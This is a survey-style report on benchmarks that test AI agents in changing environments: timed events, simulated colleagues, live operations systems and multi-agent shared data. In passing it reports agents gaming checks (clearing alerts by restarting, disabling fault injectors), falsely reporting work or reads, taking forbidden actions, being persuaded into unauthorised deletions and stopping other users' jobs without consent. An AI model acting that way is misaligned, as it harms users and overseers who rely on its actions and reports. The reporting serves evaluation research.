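In one published example, a user wants to forward a streaming password to his father as soon as his mother sends it. The agent had asked her for it in a chat, so it searches the chat app. She emails the password instead, and a notification interrupts the search. The agent then turns to the email and forwards the password.

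ARE delivers notifications just before each call to the model. If an email arrives while the model is composing an action, the agent sees it only after the action has taken effect. Unlike ClawMark, Gaia2 can therefore create a check-to-use gap within a single step.

The default notifications cover most of the changes an agent would expect, such as replies to its own messages, but not others, such as new apartment listings and discount codes. The adaptability scores therefore mostly measure how agents respond to changes they are notified about, not how well they find the rest.

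### How Gaia2 scores an agent's actions

Gaia2 compares each of the agent's write actions, those that change something, with a reference solution written by a person. The agent can read any amount without penalty. To succeed, it must use the same write tools as the reference solution, the same number of times and with correct details, and it must complete each step before any others that depend on it. A program checks exact details such as ID numbers, while a language model judges free text such as the wording of an email.

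According to *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), an action also counts only if it falls within a set time window, measured from the events it depends on. Froger and colleagues compared the automatic scorer with human labels on 450 runs and found 98% agreement. A language model judging the runs alone agreed with the labels on 72%.

### What the 2025 results show about speed

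GPT-5, set to reason at length, led the original results from September 2025 with 42.1% across seven categories. It scored zero on the time tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking led with 8.5%.

Froger and colleagues then repeated the time tasks without counting the time the models spent generating their output. GPT-5's score rose from 0% to 34.4%, and the score of Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could choose the right actions in about a third of these tasks, but it acted too late when generation time counted.

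These scores depend on server speed as well as the model, so a model can miss a deadline just because its server is busy. Some tasks also require several actions within a short time, but the test program lets the agent take only one at a time. People might struggle with the deadlines too, since Froger and colleagues report that an average human annotator can solve every task, but more slowly than any of the models.

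### Newer Gaia2 scores

GPT-5's 42.1% is still the top score on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, which lists no submission after 30 September 2025. The newest scores found are in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used only four of Gaia2's seven categories, with 32 tasks in each. The table compares these scores with the leading 2025 scores in the same categories. "Team" is the paper's own system, in which a coordinating model assigns parts of a task to helper agents.

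| Agent | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Time | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 69.2% | 79.6% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking, 2025 | 62.1% | 60.6% | 42.1% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single agent, 2026 | 50.0% | 84.4% | 28.1% | 25.0% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, single agent, 2026 | 37.5% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 28.1% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, team, 2026 | 56.3% | 90.6% | 31.3% | 37.5% | 53.9% |
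| DeepSeek V4 Flash, team, 2026 | 59.4% | 87.5% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 55.5% |

The clearest gain is on the time tasks. Both newer models are built for speed, which probably helped, if the two groups ran the clock the same way. Adaptability has barely improved. The lead of 46.9% over 42.1% amounts to only one or two of the category's 32 tasks. Neither source tests the strongest current models, which may do much better.

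Feng and colleagues also tested AutoAgents, an older system that fixes each helper's role before work begins. It scored zero on adaptability with all three models they tried, while the same models working alone scored between 21.9% and 37.5%. In their own system, a helper can pause at any point, report what has changed and ask for different instructions or tools. They also tried having the coordinator step in at regular intervals. Stepping in more often helped on the adaptability tasks but could interrupt the work and lower overall success.

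Some other Gaia2 scores may be unreliable. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, adapted Gaia2 and dozens of other benchmarks to run on a common system. Human reviewers examined four of the adapted Gaia2 tasks. In all four, events required for a passing score never happened, so no agent could have passed. The reviewers saw only tasks that leading models had mostly failed, so the other tasks may not have this fault. Static tests can't have it, because they don't depend on events that happen during the task.

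### Knowing when to wait

Sometimes an agent should do nothing until the environment changes. Maldaner and colleagues give the example of concert tickets that aren't on sale yet. Reloading the page won't make the sale start sooner, and searching other sites won't help if only one site will sell them.

An agent that assumes only its own actions can change the environment will treat the missing tickets as a problem to solve. It will reload, search elsewhere or try another route. Without a tool for waiting, the agent has to keep acting or give up, because its final message ends the task.

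SentinelBench has 100 tasks on imitation websites, with a default time limit of ten minutes. In 38 of them, the agent only has to watch and report, for example when a share price reaches a certain level. In 42, it also has to do something, such as opening new messages to look for an attachment. In the other 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. These 20 tasks catch agents that report success just before time runs out.

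Microsoft compared two tools for waiting. `sleep` pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds before it checks the page again. `wait_for` saves the page's text and compares it with the current text every second. When something new appears, the tool prompts the model to judge whether it is the awaited event, and keeps waiting if it isn't. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested.

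| Measure | Repeated checking (`sleep`) | Change detection (`wait_for`) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success, tasks of up to 10 minutes | 68% | 75% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Success, tasks of up to 40 minutes | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |

When tasks became four times as long, the cost of repeated checking roughly quadrupled, while the cost of change detection only doubled. Agents with `sleep` often paused for just 5 to 10 seconds, or not at all, and each check of the page required another model call. One 40-minute task cost $31.15.

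GPT-5.4 also stopped watching early when it used `sleep`. It passed only 70% of the tasks in which the event never came, compared with 95% with `wait_for`. In some of these runs, it ended the task with a message that it hadn't found what the user was waiting for.

In the full *SentinelBench* paper (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), all three models did worse with the change-detection tool, `wait_for`, than with `sleep` on tasks that required action. GPT-5.4 passed 50% of them with `wait_for` and 60% with `sleep`, a difference of only four tasks. A plausible reason is that `wait_for` monitors the open page, so it can miss information that appears only after the agent opens a message or a job listing. The same limit would apply in a real office, where an agent monitoring its inbox would miss a spreadsheet change that sends no notification.

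### Which of these failures would do harm?

Many of the failures in these tests would leave work late or unfinished without damaging anything. ClawMark comes closest to measuring harm separately. The seven models it tested took a forbidden action in 26 of 385 checks, or 6.8%. Only three of the 26 were irreversible changes. At least seven came from one project-management task, in which every model broke a rule.

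Even these figures don't measure harm from outside changes, because an agent can leak a confidential file in a static environment too. The checks also cover only actions that a task's author thought to forbid. If an agent overwrote a colleague's new spreadsheet entry, it would lose points only if a check covered that entry.

Gaia2 is stricter, because a write action that isn't in the reference solution fails the run. For example, an agent would fail if it deleted a meeting by mistake and then recreated it. Comparing the calendar before and after might reveal nothing wrong, although the guests could have received a cancellation. But Gaia2 gives the same zero to an agent that orders a cab a minute late and one that sends a private message to the wrong person, so its scores can't show how often agents do harm. A run also ends once the scorer finds a failure, so the scores miss any harm the agent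 might have done later.

SentinelBench provides the least evidence about harm. In one task, the agent must watch for unread chats without opening them, because the user doesn't want colleagues to see that their messages have been read. But under the scoring rule for watching tasks, an agent that opened every chat would still pass if it reported the event after it happened.

The early stopping that SentinelBench found could still be dangerous in other tasks. When GPT-5.4 stops watching too soon, the user gets a useless message. Kimi K2.5 also acted before the awaited information had arrived when it approved the car insurance claim a day early, and in a real office that mistake might have led the insurer to pay money it didn't owe.

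SentinelBench also uses events whose effects last, so an agent that notices one late can still pass. Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet included tasks with a brief opportunity, such as buying a share if its price dips below $500. In such a task, an agent that took 50 seconds to react, about the median for GPT-5.4 with `wait_for`, might order the share after the price had recovered.

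## What do simulated colleagues and background jobs add to a test?

Simulated colleagues show whether an agent can ask for information, resist persuasion and guide another person. They seldom show whether the agent notices changes other people make, because most simulated colleagues change nothing unless the agent asks. Background activity on a live system makes an agent's work harder. One operations test ran the same problems with and without background activity, and three of the four agents diagnosed about 10 percentage points fewer problems correctly with it.

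### Colleagues who only talk

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with its own websites for code, documents, project planning and chat. In some of its 175 tasks, the agent must ask a simulated colleague for information missing from the task description. In one, it has to fill in a tax form and ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays every colleague, using a profile of the person's role, responsibilities and projects.

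The simulated colleagues in this test answer messages but don't edit the agent's files or reorganise its project. According to *ClawMark*, later changes in the test come mainly from the interaction itself.

Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points. If *F* is 1 when the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise, its score is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*.

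An agent that earns 4 of 8 points therefore scores 25%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% on average. That model is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reuses the simulated company to test agents that have a large set of tools.

Some failures involved the simulated colleagues. In one run, a colleague named Alex told the agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi next, but the agent considered the task finished and never contacted her. In another, the agent couldn't find the right person in the chat program, so it gave a different user that person's name. A real employee would probably have noticed the new name and objected.

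*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) adapted three of the same websites and gave some of the simulated colleagues harmful goals. GPT-4o plays these colleagues. Each has a goal and a suggested strategy, and can reply to a message, stay silent or leave. In one task, a sales director, Mark, wants the agent to delete two departments' lines from a budget, though he has no authority to remove them. His suggested strategy is to call the file a "preview version" and the deletion a temporary clean-up.

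A program checks the final state for specific harms, such as a deleted file. GPT-4.1 also reads the record of each run and judges whether the agent attempted or completed the unsafe action. Many agents got stuck before they reached the risky part of the task. Among the runs that reached it, GPT-4.1 judged 49% unsafe for Claude Sonnet 4, 53% for GPT-5 and 73% for o3-mini. The paper tested no newer models.

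The true rates of unsafe behavior were probably higher. In a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, human reviewers labeled 72% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 labeled only 36% unsafe, partly because it often marked an agent as never having reached the risky part when it had.

The results don't show that malicious colleagues made agents less safe. When the user meant well, the models acted unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks without a colleague and in 45% to 69% of tasks with a malicious one. The two groups contain different tasks, so a fair comparison would need the same tasks with a neutral colleague.

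Mark also never edits the budget himself. The test measures whether he can persuade the agent to delete the lines, not whether the agent would notice if he deleted them while it was working.

### A customer who shares control

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the customer-service test τ-bench so that the simulated customer can act as well as talk. The agent works for a phone company and helps a customer whose phone isn't working properly. It can read and change the customer's account. The customer, played by GPT-4.1, has 30 tools for reading and changing a mock phone, such as turning airplane mode on or off.

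The account and the phone affect each other. If the agent enables roaming on the account, the customer's phone can connect abroad. But the agent can't see the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check settings and report back.

The tasks are built from small faults, each with one function that creates it, one that fixes it and one that checks the result. Combining the faults produced 2,285 tasks, and the main test uses 114 of them. An agent succeeds if the final state passes the checks, for instance if the phone has service again.

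τ²-bench has shared control, but it excludes the most troublesome kind of outside change, which happens while the agent is thinking. Only one side acts at a time, and the customer is supposed to use the phone's tools only when the agent asks. A real customer might get impatient and restart the phone while the agent is still looking at the account, but such a race cannot occur in τ²-bench.

In the original results, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. The top two models on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, now both score 99.1%.

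### Separating reasoning from coordination

Barres and colleagues ran the phone tasks in three ways to find out why agents failed.

- Working alone, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success, and it controls the phone as well as the account.
- With shared control, it has to work through the customer as usual.
- With a known solution, it gets the correct sequence of actions but still has to get the customer to carry out the steps on the phone.

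When an agent fails while working alone, the fault must lie in its reasoning or tool use, since no customer is involved. Any additional failures when the agent and customer share control should come from coordination. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower with shared control than alone, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. Both improved when they were given the solution, o4-mini more so, so working out what to do was also part of the difficulty.

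The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adding a simulated customer. An agent working alone also has less to find out, because it reads the phone directly and has the criteria for success. When there is a simulated customer, the agent loses the point if the customer makes a mistake.

Human reviewers found mistakes that made the task impossible in 3 of 50 phone conversations, although one caption in the paper says there were none. At that rate, the simulator's mistakes would account for at most 6 of GPT-4.1's 18 points. But the sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

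Long tasks were also hard for reasons other than coordination. When a solution needed more than seven actions, success with shared control fell close to zero, and the advantage of working alone shrank.

### Live software with scripted faults

Several tests give agents the job of a site reliability engineer, which is to keep online services running. The software is real and runs on a real cluster, so a bad repair can break it further. Test builders script the disturbances by generating customer traffic and introducing faults.

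The amount of background activity varies a lot between tests. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes ITBench, AIOpsLab, SREGym and SRE-Marathon as tests on live systems with background noise. But according to *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), ITBench and AIOpsLab mostly inject one failure into an otherwise clean system.

Clark and colleagues also report that agents in those two tests can find and switch off the programs that inject the faults. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, an agent could clear the alert by repeatedly restarting programs, without fixing the fault. Clark and colleagues built a competing test, so they had a reason to look for such flaws.

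A newer version, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), gives the agent saved records of an incident instead of a live system, so nothing changes while the agent works. The best score in May 2026 was 47%, by Claude Opus 4.7, so diagnosing a failure can be hard even without outside changes.

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, went furthest in the other direction and let dozens of faults overlap.

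| Test | What the agent works on | Activity during the run | Does a result isolate its effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIOpsLab | Live system | Mostly a single injected failure | None found |
| ITBench | Live system | Mostly a single injected failure | None found |
| ITBench-AA | Saved incident records | None | Not applicable |
| SREGym | Live system | Generated traffic, injected faults and brief disturbances | Yes, for the disturbances |
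| SRE-Marathon | Live system | Generated traffic and about 60 overlapping faults | No, other conditions also differed |

### What brief disturbances do to a diagnosis

In each of SREGym's 90 problems, the agent must name the cause of a failure and then repair it. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and a program checks whether the system has recovered.

In the noisy version, the test software starts two random disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. A disturbance might restart an unrelated program, slow down the network or overload a machine. The disturbances clear up without help and have nothing to do with the main failure. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded in the quiet and noisy versions. Stratus is an agent built for operations work.

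| Agent and model | Diagnosis, quiet | Diagnosis, noisy | Repair, quiet | Repair, noisy | Both, quiet | Both, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 | 62.6 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 60.7 | 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 53.3 | 45.9 |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 39.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 27.4 | 26.7 |

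Each figure covers 270 runs, so the 10-point drops in diagnosis are unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of one or two points could easily be. Clark and colleagues found that agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the main failure. In several runs, the agent found evidence of the true cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance the agent was investigating.

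Repairs held up better for three of the four agents. An agent with the wrong diagnosis could see that the failure persisted and try something else. The exception was Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, whose repair rate fell by 17 points. Stratus can undo a repair and try again, so a temporary disturbance may have made some correct repairs look like failures. Clark and colleagues don't test this explanation.

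The effect also varied across problems. On the 13 problems with the newest kinds of failure, Claude Code succeeded at both steps in 28% of quiet runs and 49% of noisy ones. Each version had only 39 runs, so the reversal could be due to chance.

These disturbances are mostly harmless, so SREGym measures how much distractions hurt an agent's performance. An agent could score well and still not notice a colleague's release that made its repair dangerous.

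### An hour of overlapping faults

In SRE-Marathon, a program introduces about 60 faults in an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, and the agent then has another 30 minutes. On average, about six faults are active at once, and the agent isn't told when one begins. Some arrive as plausible code changes that pass the usual automatic checks and go live through the build pipeline, which the agent can also use for repairs.

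Every two minutes, the test software starts the agent and gives it all the alerts so far and its own saved files. The system keeps changing during and between these sessions. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of the alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

The agent earns a third of the credit for each fault by linking the right alerts to an incident. It earns another third if it then names the faulty service and component, and the last third if it also repairs the fault. Attempting a forbidden operation halves the agent's total, but no system attempted one.

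Keep-agent, which groups alerts with fixed rules and calls a language model once per session, had the best score, 41.3 out of 100. A program with no language model came next with 33.5. Codex and Claude Code scored between 8 and 20. Tian and colleagues ran the agents on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, not on the strongest models available, and limited the cost of each run to less than $8.

No system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. One reason is that the test removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. Keep-agent, running on Kimi K2.5, took a median of 188 seconds to detect the faults it found, which would leave less than a minute to repair a fault that lasts 4 minutes.

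In one run, Claude Code tried three repairs that failed before it chose the right one, restoring the previous version. The test removed the fault two minutes later, before the repair could take effect. In a real company, a faulty release would usually stay in place until somebody dealt with it.

Tian and colleagues also ran a simple agent under lighter loads. It scored 38.9 with five faults and 34.8 with ten, compared with 25.4 in the full test. These scores are consistent with overlapping faults causing failures, but the shorter runs also differed in location, time between sessions and the sequence of faults. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of load.

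SRE-Marathon provides a useful baseline for measuring the harm agents do. Tian and colleagues ran each fault schedule with and without an agent, then compared the number of failed or slow customer requests. One agent running on Kimi K2.5 led to 50% more of these requests than having no agent. Codex led to 32% more with Kimi K2.5 but 14% fewer with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Small differences in the number of bad requests mean little. One system, ORBIT, appears never to have intervened, since it has no figure for the share of its actions that were risky. Its runs still had 7% and 1% fewer bad requests than the baseline, so two runs of the same schedule can differ by several percent without any intervention.

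### Changes that the agent sets off

Some background jobs are triggered only by the agent's own actions. World of Workflows, a 2026 benchmark, tests agents on business software in which hidden workflows change records after the agent acts. In the online shop, marking an order as paid might make one job reserve the stock and another cancel a payment reminder. If the agent later finds that the order was never paid and changes the status back, the stock may stay reserved and the customer may never get the reminder.

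The agent triggered the workflows that made these changes, but nothing in its context mentions the changes. Rereading the order wouldn't show them, because they are in other records. A test environment without such workflows can't reveal this mistake, even if the agent makes it every time.

### How lifelike are simulated colleagues?

A colleague played by a language model can be more patient and talkative than a real one, or more erratic. *OpenAgentSafety* returns the colleague's reply as the result of the agent's message, so colleagues seem to be always available. Real colleagues may answer hours later, or act on a message without replying. Tests with timed events, such as Gaia2, handle delays better.

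Erratic behavior by simulated people is easier to measure. Barres and colleagues had two reviewers check each of a set of conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer. The reviewers found at least one mistake in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. Mistakes made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones. Xu and colleagues examined the 41 tasks that involve simulated colleagues and found only one faulty run. The simulated colleagues in those tasks mostly answer simple questions, which leaves less room for mistakes.

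The choice of model for the simulated person can also change which agent scores higher. Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom*, a page of collected results, lists HyperCLOVA X 32B Think at 92.3% when GPT-5.1 played the customer and 65.1% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-5.1 as the agent scored 81.2% and 80.9% with the same two simulators, so it ranked below HyperCLOVA with the first and above it with the second. The runs may have differed in other ways, but HyperCLOVA's 27-point gap is a good reason to report results with more than one simulator.

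A simulated customer's character description may also affect how well agents do. In τ²-bench, agents did better with a customer described as a patient office administrator than with one described as an easily flustered retired librarian. With no description, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. But each task had only one of the three versions, chosen at random, so some of these differences may come from the tasks.

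Test builders have three main ways to make simulated people more reliable, and the first is to script them. A scripted colleague makes the same change at the same point in every run, but can't answer a question that its author didn't expect. SWE-Touch combines a prepared edit with messages written by a model.

A second way to reduce mistakes by a simulated person is to restrict what that person can do. The phone tools in τ²-bench return plain readings, such as whether airplane mode is on, so the customer has less opportunity to invent facts. The customer made a mistake in only 16% of the phone conversations, well below the airline and retail rates. The phone tasks were also new and differed in other ways, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

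Current scores suggest that the phone simulator now makes few serious mistakes, since an agent could hardly reach 99% if 6% of the conversations were impossible to complete. But the simulator is reliable partly because the simulated customer does little on their own initiative. This seriously limits its use for testing outside changes, because such a test needs colleagues who act without being asked, for example by editing a file.

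The third check is to compare simulated people with real ones. Reviewers for τ²-bench checked whether the simulated customer followed its instructions and sounded natural, but this doesn't show whether real customers behave that way. A stronger check would have real people play the customer or colleague in a sample of tasks, with the same tools and goals. If the agents kept the same ranking and made the same kinds of mistakes, builders could trust the simulator for the remaining tasks. No such comparison has been found for these three tests.

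## What happens when several agents change the same things?

When several agents can change the same data, they can overwrite each other's work or act on information that another agent has already replaced. Locks and version checks prevent much of this. But agent teams also fail when no agent sets priorities, when agents don't do what they said they would, or when no agent checks the finished product. These failures can happen even when no two agents act at the same time.

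One way to distinguish the two kinds of harm is to imagine the agents taking full turns, so that each one reads, decides and writes before the next starts. Any harm that would still occur came from poor coordination, and the rest came from timing.

### Two agents editing one plan

Suppose two agents at the online shop share a plan for the night's work, and its version number goes up by one at each save. Both agents read version 7, in which the repair of the stuck orders starts at 1 a.m. Agent A adds a step to back up the orders table before the repair and saves version 8. Agent B, still working from version 7, moves the repair to 3 a.m. and saves the whole plan as version 9, which erases the backup step. Both agents report success.

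This is a lost update. In *S-Bus*, the coordination software proposal mentioned earlier, Sajjad Khan calls the pattern behind it a structural race, in which two agents read version *v* of an item and both commit (save) changes based on *v*, the second without rereading the item after the first commit. A program can find such races in a log of reads and commits without understanding the plan.

The usual remedy is for each commit to include the number of the version it replaces. B's commit is based on version 7, but the server now holds version 8, so it rejects the commit. B reads the plan again and changes the time in version 8, so version 9 contains both edits.

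Khan's earlier drafts counted something as a race only if it left the shared data in a state that was not on any valid route to the goal. Reviewers called this circular because there is no agreed way to decide which routes are valid. Under the current definition, whether something is a race therefore doesn't depend on whether the result makes sense. If both agents add the same backup step, that is a race even though nothing is lost. A plan can also go wrong without a race. Suppose A's backup runs from 2 to 4 a.m., and B reads this in version 8 but still moves the repair to 3 a.m. Every reading was up to date, but the repair now starts during the backup.

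### How often do agents act on outdated readings?

An agent can also act on an outdated reading without overwriting anything. B might read the plan and write a notice telling customers that the repair starts at 1 a.m., while A is moving it to 3 a.m. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, calls this "stale generation". Agent *i* reads an item at time *r<sub>i</sub>*, agent *j* changes the item at *w<sub>j</sub>*, and *i* commits its own work at *w<sub>i</sub>*, with

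*r<sub>i</sub>* < *w<sub>j</sub>* < *w<sub>i</sub>*.

The value that agent *i* read must also differ from the value that agent *j* wrote. This definition covers more than structural races because agent *i* may commit to a different item.

Khan looked for the anomaly in 600 sessions, 100 for each of six scenarios modelled on example projects for AutoGen and LangGraph, two frameworks for building agent teams. It arose in 90 sessions (15%), all from the one scenario with shared changeable data, in which a planner, an executor and a monitor used a common workspace. The rate in that scenario was therefore 90%, and the overall 15% depends on the mix of scenarios. The table adds the results of Khan's other tests.

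| Sessions | Sessions with the anomaly |
| --- | --- |
| Five example scenarios without shared changeable data | 0 of 500 |
| Example scenario with a shared workspace | 90 of 100 |
| A planner followed by an executor | 1 of 100 |
| A reporter, a triager and an engineer handling a ticket | 35 of 100 |
| An editor and a reviewer working on one document | 100 of 100 |
| Existing records from other multi-agent systems | 0 of 600 |

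All rows except the last come from one model, GPT-4o, in one framework, AutoGen, with the agents taking turns in a fixed order. Khan also designed the editor-and-reviewer test so that both agents would read the document before either wrote to it, which guaranteed the anomaly. The test still shows that fixed turns don't prevent outdated readings if an agent can read in one turn and write in a later one.

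The zero in the last row is based on only the 600 of 1,242 records that Khan's software could interpret, and few of those involved agents reading and writing shared data. It suggests that the anomaly is rare where agents mostly exchange messages, but it is little evidence of how often the anomaly occurs in teams built around a shared workspace.

A further test suggests that a team's design matters more than the model. Khan ran several team designs with GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2. Designs in which one agent read an item while another was changing it produced the anomaly in all 20 runs with each model, while designs that avoided this overlap never produced it.

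Many of these outdated readings may be harmless. In one shared-workspace session, the executor read a task to plan and carry out the organisation of a file store. The planner then reworded the task to "continue" carrying it out. An executor with the old wording would probably have done much the same work.

Khan tested how often an outdated reading changes an agent's decision by giving agents the same prompt with the old value and then with the new one. The decision changed in all 43 cases where a reviewer agent was assessing a document, in 18 of 33 where an engineer agent was resolving a ticket, and in none of 100 where an editor agent was writing its own text. In all these cases, the agent had read an item before anyone had filled it in. When Khan instead replaced one real value with another in a controlled test, the agent gave a ticket a different priority in 150 of 200 cases.

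Khan also found lost updates in existing products. One is Letta, which lets several agents share a block of memory and warns about simultaneous edits in its documentation. When Khan asked four agents to add a step to a shared plan at the same time, over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. They would have survived if each agent had finished its edit before the next one read the plan.

In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, the to-do list was visible during a run but vanished at the end because a later step overwrote it with an empty value. Khan groups this with the lost updates, but taking turns would not have prevented it, since the list was already complete when the later step ran. The fault was that one component could accidentally erase another's data.

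### Does a version check improve the result?

*S-Bus* applies the version check to everything an agent has read, not just the item it is changing. If an agent writes a migration script based on version 3 of a database description, and another agent then publishes version 4, the server rejects the script until the first agent has read the new description.

Khan tested this with four GPT-4o mini agents designing a data pipeline. Each agent wrote one of four linked documents and read all four. Without the check, 590 of 639 commits relied on an outdated reading, compared with none of the 638 commits accepted with the check. The check rejected about 15 commits per trial, roughly one for each it accepted.

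The 92% rate without the check came from four agents writing at once to documents that depended on each other, so it isn't an estimate for real teams. The rate was about the same whether the pipeline served a hospital or a games company. Khan didn't measure whether the outdated readings made the designs worse.

Two other experiments did assess the results, using a GPT-4o mini judge that Khan hadn't validated against people on this task. When each agent had its own document, the judge rated all 600 results coherent, with or without the check. When four agents wrote to a single document, the judge found contradictions in all 90 trials with the check and 77 of 90 without it.

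The check made contradictions more common because it preserved more of the agents' work. Without it, only one of every four contributions survived, so fewer could conflict. With it, an agent whose commit failed had to read the latest version before trying again, and then added its own view. One agent might set the share of stocks in an investment plan at 65%, and the next might set it at 60%. The retries in effect made the agents take turns, so these contradictions came from poor coordination.

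Having every agent read the latest version can even make a team's work worse. In a similar test with one shared item, the judge found errors in 41% of results when all the agents did this, and in 29% when one agent kept working from an old copy. Khan attributes the difference to the up-to-date agents all proposing fixes for the same step, while the outdated one worked on something else.

A version check also needs a record of what each agent has read. S-Bus gets this from the server's log of requests, because agents' own reports are unreliable. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini agents fetched all the shared items at each step, then listed the ones they had used. In a sample of 400 cases, a model judge found that 32% of the claimed uses were unsupported, and a human annotator put the figure at 49%. If a server used such lists, it would reject commits because of changes to items that hadn't affected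 them.

The log has the opposite limitation, since it records what an agent fetched but not what influenced it. Agents also rely heavily on text they already have. In another experiment, only 26% of the items agents referred to in a step had been fetched in that step. S-Bus therefore keeps each agent's earlier reads in the log for the whole session and checks those too.

### Coding agents in separate copies

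Giving each agent its own copy of the code keeps agents from directly overwriting each other's work, but their changes still have to work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests this on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of the code and build different features. They can message each other but can't see each other's files. At the end, the test software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

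GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but didn't significantly raise their success rate. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29% of runs had merge conflicts, compared with 51% otherwise. Agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines, but in one run they agreed on this and still failed because they hadn't discussed what values their code should use.

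Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand. In 42%, one agent had explained its plan and the other carried on as though that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the merged code didn't contain the check. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, such as by leaving a direct question unanswered.

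On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If features succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, about 83% each, all three would work 57% of the time and all four 47%. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that coordination gets harder as the team grows, although the sample is small.

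It is hard to tell whether timing or poor coordination caused these failures. No code changed unexpectedly while an agent was working, but both agents started from the same version, and neither could build on the other's finished work. If the second agent had started from the first one's result, it could have seen the missing check and the chosen values. CooperBench doesn't test agents working in sequence like this. Its single-agent condition comes closest, but that agent also knows both assignments from the start.

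Taking turns also limits how much agents can do in parallel. In Carlini's compiler project, 16 agents all fixed the same kernel bug. Making them work strictly one at a time would have prevented the duplication but removed the benefit of having 16 agents. Giving them different files to debug kept them all busy.

### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those tests share a goal. In a company, each agent may work for a different employee who wants part of the same limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent that received everyone's requests. The table shows results for three of the paper's four settings when team members could message each other. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. The third gives the share of cases in which an urgent clinic patient got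 an appointment in time and the patient they displaced was rebooked.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the computing test, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a test that measured only the team's total output would have rewarded it.

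Timing explains little of this loss. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, the Claude teams did better at every size. When the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outscored the single agent.

The merge queue already let changes into the repository one at a time, but the agents didn't put the most valuable ones first. Opus 5 teams nearly reached the best possible result once they knew the release manager's priorities. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams often had all the facts about an urgent patient but booked them for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Stricter booking instructions, along with two other rules, raised the teams' success rate from 71% to 95%.

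The fourth setting does show a clear timing problem. Groups of users order food or book trips through their agents, and one user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of completed team orders and bookings, the agent that placed the order or booking had been sent this request, or its own user had made it. But the request was in that agent's context when it acted in only 47% to 67% of them. Agents honoured the request in 56% to 68% of cases when they had it in context, and in 19% to 36% when they didn't.

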